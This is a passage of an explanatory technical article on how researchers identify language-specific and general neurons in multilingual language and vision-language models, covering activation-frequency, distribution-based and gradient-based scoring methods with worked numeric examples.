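# Language-specific and general neurons in multilingual multimodal models: what activation and t-SNE analyses can and cannot show

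## Neurons and activations in multilingual vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Multilingual ones can describe a photograph in French or translate a Chinese product label into English. Much of the computation happens in simple numerical units called neurons, and a mid-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. Research on text-only models, and more recently on vision-language models, suggests that neurons specialize by language to some degree. Researchers call a neuron *language-specific* if it seems to be used for one language in particular, and *general* or *language-agnostic* if it seems to be used about equally for all of them.

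Researchers look for language-specific neurons partly to explain how one network handles many languages. They also hope to fine-tune (train further) only the part of a model that deals with language. In *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used neuron activations to choose a few early layers of several vision-language models, and improved multilingual question answering by training about 14% of the parameters. Finding the neurons for German might also let researchers switch a model's output to German by hand.

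The running example is *MNAFT* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of image translation, which means translating the text that appears inside a picture. Li, Deng and colleagues sorted a model's neurons into language-specific and general ones, then fine-tuned a selection of them. They offered average activations and t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, as evidence for these labels.

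### One request, from picture to translation

One case that Li and colleagues discuss is an advertisement with the words "100% Genuine Leather. High quality wallets." A user might ask for this text in German. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-VL, an openly released model from Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts of the model: a vision encoder, a connector (which it calls a "merger") and a language model.

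The model first rescales the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. If the advertisement measures 560 by 560 pixels, that gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 patches. The encoder represents each patch as a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers, and updates these vectors through 32 layers. In four of these layers a patch exchanges information with the whole image, and in the other 28 only with patches in the same small window. The request for German enters the computation after the encoder, so nothing the encoder computes can depend on it.

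The connector then joins the vectors of each group of four adjacent patches and passes them through a small two-layer network. This turns the 1,600 patches into 400 image tokens. Each image token is a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for text tokens, which are words and pieces of words. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that length is 3,584.

The patch vectors go into the language model's input together with the user's instruction. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the Qwen2.5-VL design as placing them in the context like the vectors of any other tokens. The language model then writes the German text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter version produced "Hohe Qualität Geldbörsen", a clumsy word-for-word rendering. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, it produced the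 idiomatic "Hochwertige Geldbörsen".

Image tokens and text tokens pass through the same neurons of the language model, so each neuron has one activation per position. For this request, that means 400 activations for the picture and perhaps a few dozen for the text. A plain average over all positions would mostly reflect the picture's activations.

The three-part design is common but not universal. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits the LLaVA models with making it standard, and the InternVL and Qwen-VL series adopted it later. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts but, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also injects features from several encoder layers directly into corresponding layers of the language model. Some experimental models drop the encoder altogether, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) finds that the language model's own layers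 then do the visual encoding. Such a model has no obvious boundary between "vision neurons" and "language neurons", whereas Qwen2.5-VL has a clear one.

### Inside one feed-forward block

The encoder and the language model are both transformers, which are stacks of layers with two components each. An attention component moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both components add their output to a running vector for each position, called the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input.

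A neuron is one element of the hidden vector in the middle of the feed-forward block. In older transformers each neuron has one set of input weights and one set of output weights. Most recent models, Qwen2.5-VL included, use a gated block, where each neuron has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write out what a single gated neuron computes. Let $x$ be the (normalised) residual-stream vector at one position. The neuron outputs the number

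$$z = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and the block adds $z \, w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The dot product $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ measures how strongly $x$ points in the direction $w_{\text{gate}}$, and likewise for $w_{\text{in}}$. Swish is the function $u / (1 + e^{-u})$. For large positive $u$ it is almost equal to $u$, for large negative $u$ it is almost zero, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The full output of the block is the sum of $z \, w_{\text{out}}$ over all its neurons.

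In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, each of the language model's 28 layers has 18,944 such neurons, about 530,000 in total. The vision encoder uses the same gated formula and has about 111,000 more. Studies differ somewhat in what they count as a neuron. For example, *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) counts each column of the block's projection matrices, which gives a different total.

### Which number is the activation?

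Two quantities in the formula could be called the neuron's activation: the product $z$, which the neuron passes on, and the gate value $a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)$. Strictly, the activation is $z$. But most work on language neurons uses $a$, following *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which counts a neuron as "activated" whenever its gate value exceeds zero.

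*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in text-only models across seven languages, the gate value was positive about 25% of the time and its product with $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ was positive about 50% of the time. The sign of the product depends on $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ as well as on the gate. If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x = 2$ and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = -3$, the gate value is about 1.76, so the neuron counts as active, and it outputs about −5.3. If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is −1 instead, the gate value is about −0.27, so the neuron counts as inactive, but it outputs about +0.8.

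So a neuron with a negative gate value can still be active. The zero threshold suits the older ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. With Swish, the threshold is a convention, and applying it can discard information. Of the neurons that the same 2026 paper assigns to English alone, 63–72% have a negative average gate value on English text. A method that only counts how often the gate is positive cannot identify these as English neurons.

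Even the exact value of $z$ doesn't show what a neuron does, because the effect also depends on $w_{\text{out}}$. Two neurons may both output +3 on German text while one pushes the residual stream towards German words and the other away from them. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 text-only models, including Qwen2.5-7B, a relative of the vision-language model above. They found that neurons in early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while those in late layers lean towards weakening it. A late neuron that fires strongly on German may therefore make German output less likely.

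Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the sign of every activation $z$ of that neuron but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Similarly, multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by ten and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by ten makes $z$ ten times larger without changing the model's output. One neuron's activations on German and French can still be compared with each other. Comparing the raw activations of different neurons, or adding them up over a layer, is much less reliable because they have no common unit. The gate value avoids this ambiguity, but only because it leaves out $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, which determine most of the neuron's effect.

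### Language-specific and general neurons

Researchers share no single test for "language-specific", so the label always depends on the method. Tang and colleagues call a neuron language-specific if it is often active for one or two languages and seldom for the others. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, found this too coarse, because many neurons are often active for several languages but not all. They reserve "language-specific" for neurons tied to exactly one language, call the in-between cases "language-related", and call a neuron general only if it is often active in every language tested.

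Other methods score a neuron by its estimated effect on the model's error rather than by how often it is active. *LLaVA-NeuMT* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) calls a neuron language-agnostic if this score varies little across language pairs. This definition of generality differs from Zhang and colleagues', and a neuron that matters to no language pair can also meet it. Li and colleagues also separate general from specific neurons by how much the score varies, but they compare it across translation tasks, such as German to English on one dataset. "Language-specific" in their study therefore means something closer to "task-specific", since each task combines a language pair with a set of images.

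Whether a neuron is labeled language-specific also depends on which languages are compared. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese, which shares many characters with it. Without Japanese in the comparison, many of these neurons would presumably have been labeled Chinese-specific.

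### Selectivity, necessity and steering

Someone who calls a neuron "a German neuron" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

*Selectivity* means that the neuron responds more to one class of input than to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured it in image classifiers with the index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

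where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the rest (they add a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero). A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the others scores 0.5. The index stays between 0 and 1 only if the averages are never negative, so it does not transfer directly to the signed activations of gated neurons. In any form, selectivity is a correlation. If all the German inputs also come from one kind of picture, a neuron that responds to that kind of picture will look selective for German.

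A neuron is *necessary* for a language if the model performs worse in that language without it. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero or an average and measuring what gets worse. Le and Li base their definition on whether switching off a set of neurons hurts the target language more than the others. Their results on the text-only model LLaMA-2-7B show how much necessity and selectivity can differ. When they switched off the neurons that Tang and colleagues' method picks for Vietnamese, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose slightly, from 0.372 to 0.383. Switching off the same number of neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output lowered it to 0.223. But those neurons were hardly specific to Vietnamese, since switching them off also lowered accuracy on an English test from 0.458 to 0.352.

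Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. If several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them changes little, even if the job is important. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by adding a training penalty that made all units of an image classifier less selective at once. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. These were convolutional networks that classified small images, and I don't expect the numbers to hold for language models. But the results show that a network can have many selective units without relying on their selectivity for accuracy.

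*Steering* means changing a model's output, in this case its language, by setting neurons to chosen values. Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons of LLaMA-2-70B to their average activation on Indonesian text. The model then answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues tried to make the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question, across 21 languages. Boosting the target language's neurons worked in 43% of cases, and also setting the neurons for the question's language to zero raised this to 55%.

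Steering is strong evidence that the neurons causally influence the output, but weaker evidence about what normally determines the model's output language, because the intervention may put neurons into combinations of values that never occur on ordinary input. Steering a set of neurons can make the model produce German even if it doesn't need those neurons to produce German normally.

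## Finding language neurons by how often and how strongly they activate

Researchers need to identify German neurons before they can ablate or steer them. Most start with language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a method from Tang and colleagues that scores each neuron by how evenly its activity is spread across languages.

### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through each model, 100 million tokens per language. For every neuron, the method then goes as follows.

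1. For each language $k$, compute the activation probability $p^k$, which is the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's gate value is above zero.
2. Divide each $p^k$ by the sum over all languages, so that the results $p'^k$ add up to one.
3. Compute the entropy $-\sum_k p'^k \log p'^k$. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language. If the neuron is equally active in all of them, it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages.
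4. Discard weak neurons, meaning those whose activation probability stays below a threshold in every language. Tang and colleagues put the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which came to 0.515 for LLaMA-2-70B.
5. From the rest, keep the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. A neuron belongs to each language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

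Here are four made-up neurons in a model with four languages. Entropy is in nats (natural logarithms), and its maximum is log 4, or about 1.39.

| Neuron | Active on German tokens | Active on tokens of each other language | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 5% | 0.72 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 1.39 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.72 |
| D | 50% | 1% | 0.28 |

Neuron A's probabilities add up to 0.75. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.8 for German and about 0.067 for each other language, so the neuron's entropy is 0.72. Neuron B has the maximum entropy, so LAPE treats it as general.

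Step 4 removes neurons like C. Each of C's probabilities is a hundredth of A's, so the two neurons have the same entropy even though C is almost never active. A place name that occurs in a few German articles could produce this pattern. With a threshold of 0.515, the filter removes C and keeps A.

It also removes D, which is a better German detector than A by most standards. D is 50 times as likely to be active in German as in any other language, compared with 12 times for A, but it is removed because it is active on only half of German tokens. The same would happen to a neuron that responds only to German verb endings, however reliably it does so, because verb endings make up too small a share of the text. LAPE therefore finds neurons that are active on most tokens in a language, not those that respond to one feature of it.

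### The cut decides how many

Because of step 5, the number of language neurons LAPE finds depends only on the model's total number of neurons. LLaMA-2-70B has about 2.29 million neurons, so LAPE finds about 23,000. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applies LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B, whose training text was about 95% English, and to Aya-23-8B, which was designed for many languages. LAPE finds 4,587 language neurons in each because the two models have the same total number of neurons. These counts therefore can't show that one model is more specialized by language than another.

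The choice of cutoff greatly affects which neurons are listed as language-specific. Gurgurov and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages, and the number of German neurons grew from 284 to 1,965.

The cut does not fix how the neurons divide among languages. In LLaMA-2-70B, Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons, against roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the six other languages. The same tendency appears in BLOOM-7B, a more evenly multilingual model, where English makes up 34% of the training text and has 445 neurons, while Indonesian makes up 1.4% and has 2,823. Having more neurons for a language therefore does not indicate that a model is good at it.

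Tang and colleagues guess that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Zhang and colleagues guess instead that English has many neurons but shares them with almost every other language, so they count as general. Any method that counts positive gate values also misses many English neurons because their values are negative, as described in the previous section. These explanations are compatible, and the counts alone cannot distinguish between them.

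### When frequency and strength disagree

Suppose neuron B is active on 90% of tokens in every language, but its average activation is 5 on German tokens and 0.5 on the others. LAPE still classifies B as general because it uses only the sign of each gate value. A method that compares average activations would classify it as German. That label seems at least as reasonable, since B adds ten times as much to the residual stream when the text is German.

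Tang and colleagues tested a variant of LAPE that uses average activations instead of probabilities. For B, the shares become 0.77 for German and 0.077 for each other language, and the entropy falls to 0.79, almost as low as A's. They preferred the original because switching off the variant's neurons in LLaMA-2-7B did more damage to languages other than the target. For example, switching off its Indonesian neurons also hurt Spanish. This is a fair reason to prefer the original's list as a whole, but we can't use it to decide how to classify a neuron like B.

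A neuron's average gate value can be slightly negative, and a negative share has no logarithm, so the variant needs an extra rule. A more general problem is that very different behaviour can produce the same average. B could average 5 on German by outputting about 5 on most tokens, or by averaging 0.5, its French average, on nine tokens out of ten and 45.5 on the tenth. In the second case, B may respond mainly to one common word or topic in the German sample, and "general" would be the better label.

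### Average precision

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a classifier. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) describe the procedure in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. To find German neurons, the procedure labels every German sentence 1 and every other sentence 0, then ranks the sentences from highest to lowest by the neuron's activation. At each German sentence in the ranking, it calculates the fraction of sentences so far that are German. The mean of these fractions is the neuron's average precision. If there are eight sentences and the two German ones rank first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83.

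The score depends only on how the sentences rank by activation, so multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten doesn't change it. This makes scores comparable between neurons, unlike raw average activations. Neuron B would score close to 1 if nearly all German sentences activated it more strongly than nearly all other sentences.

Kojima and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The lowest-scoring neurons are those whose activation drops for German, which LAPE does not look for. With four languages in equal numbers, a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on language scores about 0.25. A neuron that activates more for every German sentence than for any other sentence scores 1, and one that activates less for every German sentence scores about 0.14. Because the lowest possible score is much closer to 0.25 than the highest is, the two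 groups of 1,000 may not be equally specific to German. As with LAPE, the researchers choose in advance how many neurons they will find.

For this reason, Tezuka and Inoue replaced average precision with the *correlation ratio*, the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that the language label accounts for. It treats rises and drops in activation alike. They interpret values above 0.1 as a correlation and values above 0.5 as a strong one. If neuron B's sentence-level activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, its ratio is 0.79, but with a standard deviation of 5 it is only 0.13. The ratio therefore reflects how noisy a neuron is, unlike a comparison of averages.

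### Parallel detection

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) score a neuron by how much removing it changes the layer's output, a method they call parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND). They define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, in attention components as well as feed-forward blocks.

The importance of a neuron $N$ for a document $c$ is

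$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

where $T(h)$ is the layer's output and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ its output with the neuron's weights set to zero. Running the layer again for every neuron would take far too long. In a feed-forward block it is also unnecessary, because removing a neuron simply takes away its contribution $z \, w_{\text{out}}$. For a single token, its importance is therefore $|z|$ times the length of $w_{\text{out}}$, and one pass through the model gives the values for all neurons in parallel. The value matrix in attention allows the same shortcut. For the query and key matrices, Zhao and colleagues approximate the effect by the change in attention weights.

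Unlike raw activations, this score is on the same scale for every neuron in a layer, because rescaling a neuron's weights leaves $|z| \, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ unchanged. But the score is local. It ignores the direction of the neuron's output, which later layers may cancel. Other researchers instead use gradients to estimate the neuron's effect on the model's final error.

PLND's selection rule is weaker than its importance score. It puts a neuron on the German list if the neuron's importance reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ on *every* German document. The rule doesn't compare German with other languages, so a neuron that contributes heavily to all text will appear on every language's list. PLND therefore directly identifies neurons that are consistently important within a language. Showing that they are specific to that language requires comparing the lists afterwards or ablating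 them, as Zhao and colleagues did with lists of about 0.13% of all neurons.

Requiring a neuron to reach the threshold on every document also makes the result depend on corpus size, because adding documents can only remove neurons from the list. If documents are independent, a neuron that reaches the threshold on 99.9% of them has a 37% chance of reaching it on all of 1,000 documents.

### Specific, related and general

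Zhang and colleagues kept LAPE's activation probabilities but changed the score to

$$\text{score} = -\sum_k p'^k \log p'^k - \lambda \max_k p^k$$

with the lowest scores best. The second term rewards neurons that are often active in at least one language, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Their procedure chooses $\lambda$ automatically, so that neurons active in all languages stay out of the selection. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a value of about 0.34. With that value A scores 0.52 and C scores 0.72, so the two no longer tie.

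Zhang and colleagues again keep the lowest 1%, then give each neuron one of three labels based on the number of languages in which its activation probability exceeds the 95th-percentile threshold. Neuron A is language-specific, neuron B is general, and a neuron that is active on 80% of German and Dutch tokens and 5% of others is language-related.

This makes "general" a more meaningful label than under LAPE, where it covers the remaining 99% of neurons, including some that are hardly ever active. Zhang and colleagues leave these rarely active neurons unlabeled.

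They tested the method on a version of Mistral-7B for mathematics in ten languages, using the model's written solutions as the text. On average, each language other than English had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones.

Some neurons' labels depend on the text used to identify them. When Zhang and colleagues switched from one set of maths problems to another, 81% of the language-specific neurons and 92% of the language-related neurons stayed the same. Further training of the model changed fewer of the language-specific neurons, with 96% staying the same. Both problem sets were school-level maths, so switching to news or conversation might well change more of the labels.

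### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware language neuron* selection (DLN), from September 2026, uses all of a neuron's gate values, including the negative ones. For each neuron and language it builds a histogram of 400 bins, which approximates the density $p^k(v)$ of the gate value $v$. It then computes an overlap coefficient for every pair of languages:

$$S[k, k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

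The overlap between two languages is the area that their histograms share, from 0 if the histograms have no values in common to 1 if they are identical. DLN divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold (0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B), DLN classifies the neuron as a language neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. The neuron is a single-language neuron if that group contains one language and a multi-language neuron if it contains more.

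DLN can distinguish the two versions of neuron B. If 70% of B's German values are higher than any value it takes in other languages, German overlaps with each of them by at most 0.30, and B is a German neuron. If B's values are similar to those in other languages on 90% of German tokens and far higher on the rest, the overlap is about 0.90, and B is not selective.

Under the rule about the smaller group, a neuron that is active in six languages but not in English is labeled an English neuron. This is common in practice. DLN's English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have an average gate value of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages. DLN's English neurons therefore often distinguish English by being less active on it, which is nearly the opposite of what "English neuron" means under LAPE.

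*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the methods by replacing the gate values of each language's neurons with their average over the other languages, then measuring how much worse the model predicts text in the target language. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of DLN's single-language neurons worsened predictions 4.9 times as much per neuron as doing the same to LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a set of translated sentences. The effect on other languages was near zero.

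The size of this advantage depends on the intervention. Replacing a value with the average from other languages removes exactly the kind of difference that DLN selects for. When the same neurons are set to zero instead, the paper's figures imply an advantage of about 2.4 times per neuron. Most of the English effect disappears, because English neurons with gate values near zero barely change when set to zero. In a control experiment, moving randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% of the damage, which rules out the objection that any neurons would do as much damage if moved as far.

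Even on identical text, the two methods mostly choose different neurons. LAPE finds 4,587 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and DLN finds 2,972 single-language neurons, but only 989 appear in both sets. Part of the gap arises because DLN puts neurons shared between languages in a separate category. The 989 neurons that both methods chose were the most selective. Altering them did about 200 times more damage in the target language than in other languages, compared with 75 times for neurons that only DLN chose and 5 times for those that only LAPE chose. Agreement between the methods therefore seems to be better evidence that a neuron is language-specific than either label alone.

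DLN also holds up better than LAPE when neurons are selected by the full activation $z$ instead of the gate value. In this model, the switch cut the ratio of target to off-target damage by 80% for LAPE and 29% for DLN. LAPE's entropy hardly varies across neurons when computed from $z$, because $z$ is positive about half the time in every language.

### Where the neurons lie

Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mostly at the two ends of LLaMA-2-70B. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have around 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. They suggest that the bottom layers convert each language into a shared representation and the top layers convert that representation back into words. In support, they show that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have the most similar representations in the middle layers.

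Gurgurov and colleagues used the same method but found most of Llama-3.1-8B's language-specific neurons in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small peaks in early layers. The pattern was similar in Mistral-Nemo and two Aya-Expanse models.

The table shows where LAPE's neurons lie in five models. The first three rows are sums of Tang and colleagues' per-layer counts, which include a neuron once for every language it belongs to. The last two rows come from counts in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which include each neuron once. For BLOOM, which has 30 layers, a "quarter" is eight layers.

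| Model | First quarter of layers | Middle | Last quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| BLOOM-7B | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 14% | 23% | 64% |

Differences between the models are the best explanation for why LAPE studies disagree. The choice of languages can't be the main reason. Gurgurov and colleagues used 21 languages and Tang and colleagues used seven, but the Llama-3.1-8B row uses the same seven as the LLaMA-2 rows and its neurons still lie late. Thresholds are also an unlikely cause, because all five rows use a 1% cut, and Tang and colleagues applied the same rules to LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and got opposite results in the early layers. How new a model is doesn't decide the result either, since BLOOM is older than LLaMA-2.

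It is less clear which property of the model matters. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest architecture or training data. LLaMA-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have very similar architectures, each with 32 layers of gated blocks, so architecture is less likely to explain the difference between them. An even balance of languages in the training data might explain BLOOM's result, but Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mostly English text.

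Vocabulary size is another possible explanation. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1 about 128,000 and BLOOM about 250,000. A small vocabulary splits words in most languages into more pieces, and the early layers may need language-specific neurons to put them back together. Mistral-7B also has 32,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found an early peak in their version of it, which fits this explanation. But the models differ in too many other ways for the pattern to establish the cause. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in vocabulary.

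LAPE's filter may also make language neurons look scarcer in the middle layers than they are. It applies the same activity threshold to the whole model, although neurons are active more often in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, gate values are positive 38% of the time in the first layer, about 16% in the quietest middle layers and 48% in the last, so a middle-layer neuron has to be much more unusual for its layer to pass. The filter does not fully explain the concentration in late layers, however, because DLN has no such threshold on activity and still places 80% of its single-language neurons in the last quarter of the same model.

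The layers where language neurons are found can also depend on the scoring method. Tezuka and Inoue used the correlation ratio and found that the neurons most closely tied to a language lie in both the first and last layers of LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Gurgurov and colleagues had found language neurons mainly in the late layers of Aya-Expanse-8B. The two studies differ in more than the scoring rule, since Tezuka and Inoue used five languages and the full activation $z$. In Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of PLND neurons stays roughly constant across layers in feed-forward blocks and drops in the middle layers only in attention.

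Some of the disagreement is about how to describe similar results. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes LAPE's distribution across layers as U-shaped, including in Llama-3.1-8B, where the early peak is 90 neurons in the fourth layer and the late peak is 691 neurons in a single layer. Gurgurov and colleagues describe much the same pattern as a concentration in later layers.

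## Sorting neurons into specific and general by their effect on the loss

LAPE and most similar scores are based on when a neuron is active. But a neuron can be very active on German text without having much effect on the German the model writes. Researchers who fine-tune models for translation therefore tend to use another score, which estimates how much the model's *loss* would change without the neuron. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct translation, and is low when the model gives each correct token a high probability.

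### Activation times gradient

Let $L(h)$ be the loss on one example as a function of a single neuron's activation $h$. Removing the neuron means setting $h$ to zero, which changes the loss by $L(0) - L(h)$. The direct way to find this difference is to run the model again without the neuron. For the language model in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, that would take about 530,000 extra runs per example. Taylor's theorem offers a shortcut:

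$$L(0) = L(h) - h\,L'(h) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,L''(\xi)$$

Here $L'(h)$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes, and $\xi$ is some value between 0 and $h$. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order Taylor score:

$$|L(0) - L(h)| \approx \left| h \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \right|$$

One forward and one backward pass give this score for every neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its gradient is −0.03, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.06, so its score is 0.06.

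Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) proposed the score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* as a way to prune image classifiers, which means deleting the parts that matter least. They dropped the last term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because the ReLU function tends to keep it small. The second reason is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL, which uses Swish gates instead of ReLU. Li and colleagues define the score slightly differently, with the gradient taken at $h = 0$. Computing that would again require a separate run for each neuron, but the formula they then use has the ordinary gradient.

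Unlike raw activations, Taylor scores are comparable between neurons, because any rescaling of the weights that makes a neuron's activation ten times larger also makes its gradient ten times smaller. The score also accounts for the direction in which a neuron pushes the residual stream, which PLND ignores.

Researchers take the absolute value of the product on each example before averaging because, as Molchanov and colleagues explain, the signed products in a well-trained network average out to about zero, even for useful neurons. But this hides whether a neuron helps or harms. A neuron that lowers the loss by 0.06 on half the examples and raises it by 0.06 on the other half scores 0.06, although removing it would leave the average loss about the same.

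### When the linear estimate fails

The score is accurate if the loss changes almost linearly as the activation falls from $h$ to zero. It can be inaccurate when there is *saturation*, meaning that the loss is flat near $h$ and changes steeply closer to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of removing $x$ is zero, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. In a smoother example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), removal changes the output by 0.993, but the linear estimate is 0.034.

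A German neuron could saturate in the same way. Once the model is almost certain to write German, slightly weakening the neuron's signal makes no difference, even if removing the neuron would make the model switch to English. The neuron would then get a low score on a task that depends on it.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a second kind of failure. A neuron affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through the later layers that read from it. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

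These errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with measured effects and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance and were, on average, about twice too large. That experiment tested connections between network components, so the figures may differ for single neurons.

Kramár and colleagues nevertheless found gradient estimates better than the other fast methods they tried. They recommend using them to rank all candidates, then intervening on the highest-ranked ones to remove false positives. The translation studies described below sort neurons by the estimate alone.

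### From average importance to variance

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, used the Taylor score to sort the neurons of a small text translation model covering eight directions among English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch. They averaged each neuron's score over all directions and called the top 90% in each layer general and the rest specific. They assigned each specific neuron to every direction in which it scored above 70% of its own maximum. In further training, they switched off all neurons except the general ones and those assigned to the current direction.

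This raised the average BLEU score from 28.87 to 30.12. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gradient in the Taylor score added little in these experiments. A simpler version that used the average size of the activation instead of the Taylor score reached 29.89. When Xie and colleagues translated from English into 12 languages, the simpler version scored slightly higher, at 36.66 against 36.58.

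Under this rule, "general" means important on average. A neuron that scores 0.1 in every direction would usually count as specific because its scores are low, and would then be assigned to all eight directions because those scores are equal.

Xie and colleagues checked their labels by erasing neurons from the trained model. Erasing half of one direction's specific neurons hurt translation in that direction badly and in the others only slightly. However, they had trained the model with those neurons switched off for most other directions, so the training procedure alone could produce this result.

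*LANDeRMT* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a large language model, BLOOM-7B, and changed the meaning of the labels. It sorted the neurons of four feed-forward layers by how much their Taylor scores varied across languages. It labeled the 90% with the lowest variance general and assigned each of the others to the language in which it scored highest. *LLaVA-NeuMT* (Wei and colleagues) and *MNAFT* (Li and colleagues), which shares an author with *LANDeRMT*, each adopted the variance rule for a vision-language model.

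### What variance measures

Here are the Taylor scores of five made-up neurons on three language pairs. The last column divides the variance of each neuron's scores by the square of their average, which removes the effect of the scores' overall size.

| Neuron | Scores | Variance | Variance ÷ average² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 9, 1, 5 | 10.7 | 0.43 |
| R | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.43 |
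| S | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 104, 96, 100 | 10.7 | 0.001 |

The method classifies P and Q as intended. P is general because it matters equally to all three pairs, and Q is specific because it matters nine times as much to the first pair as to the second. R's scores have the same proportions as Q's but are ten times smaller, so their variance is a hundred times smaller. In a layer with many neurons like Q, the method would classify R as general.

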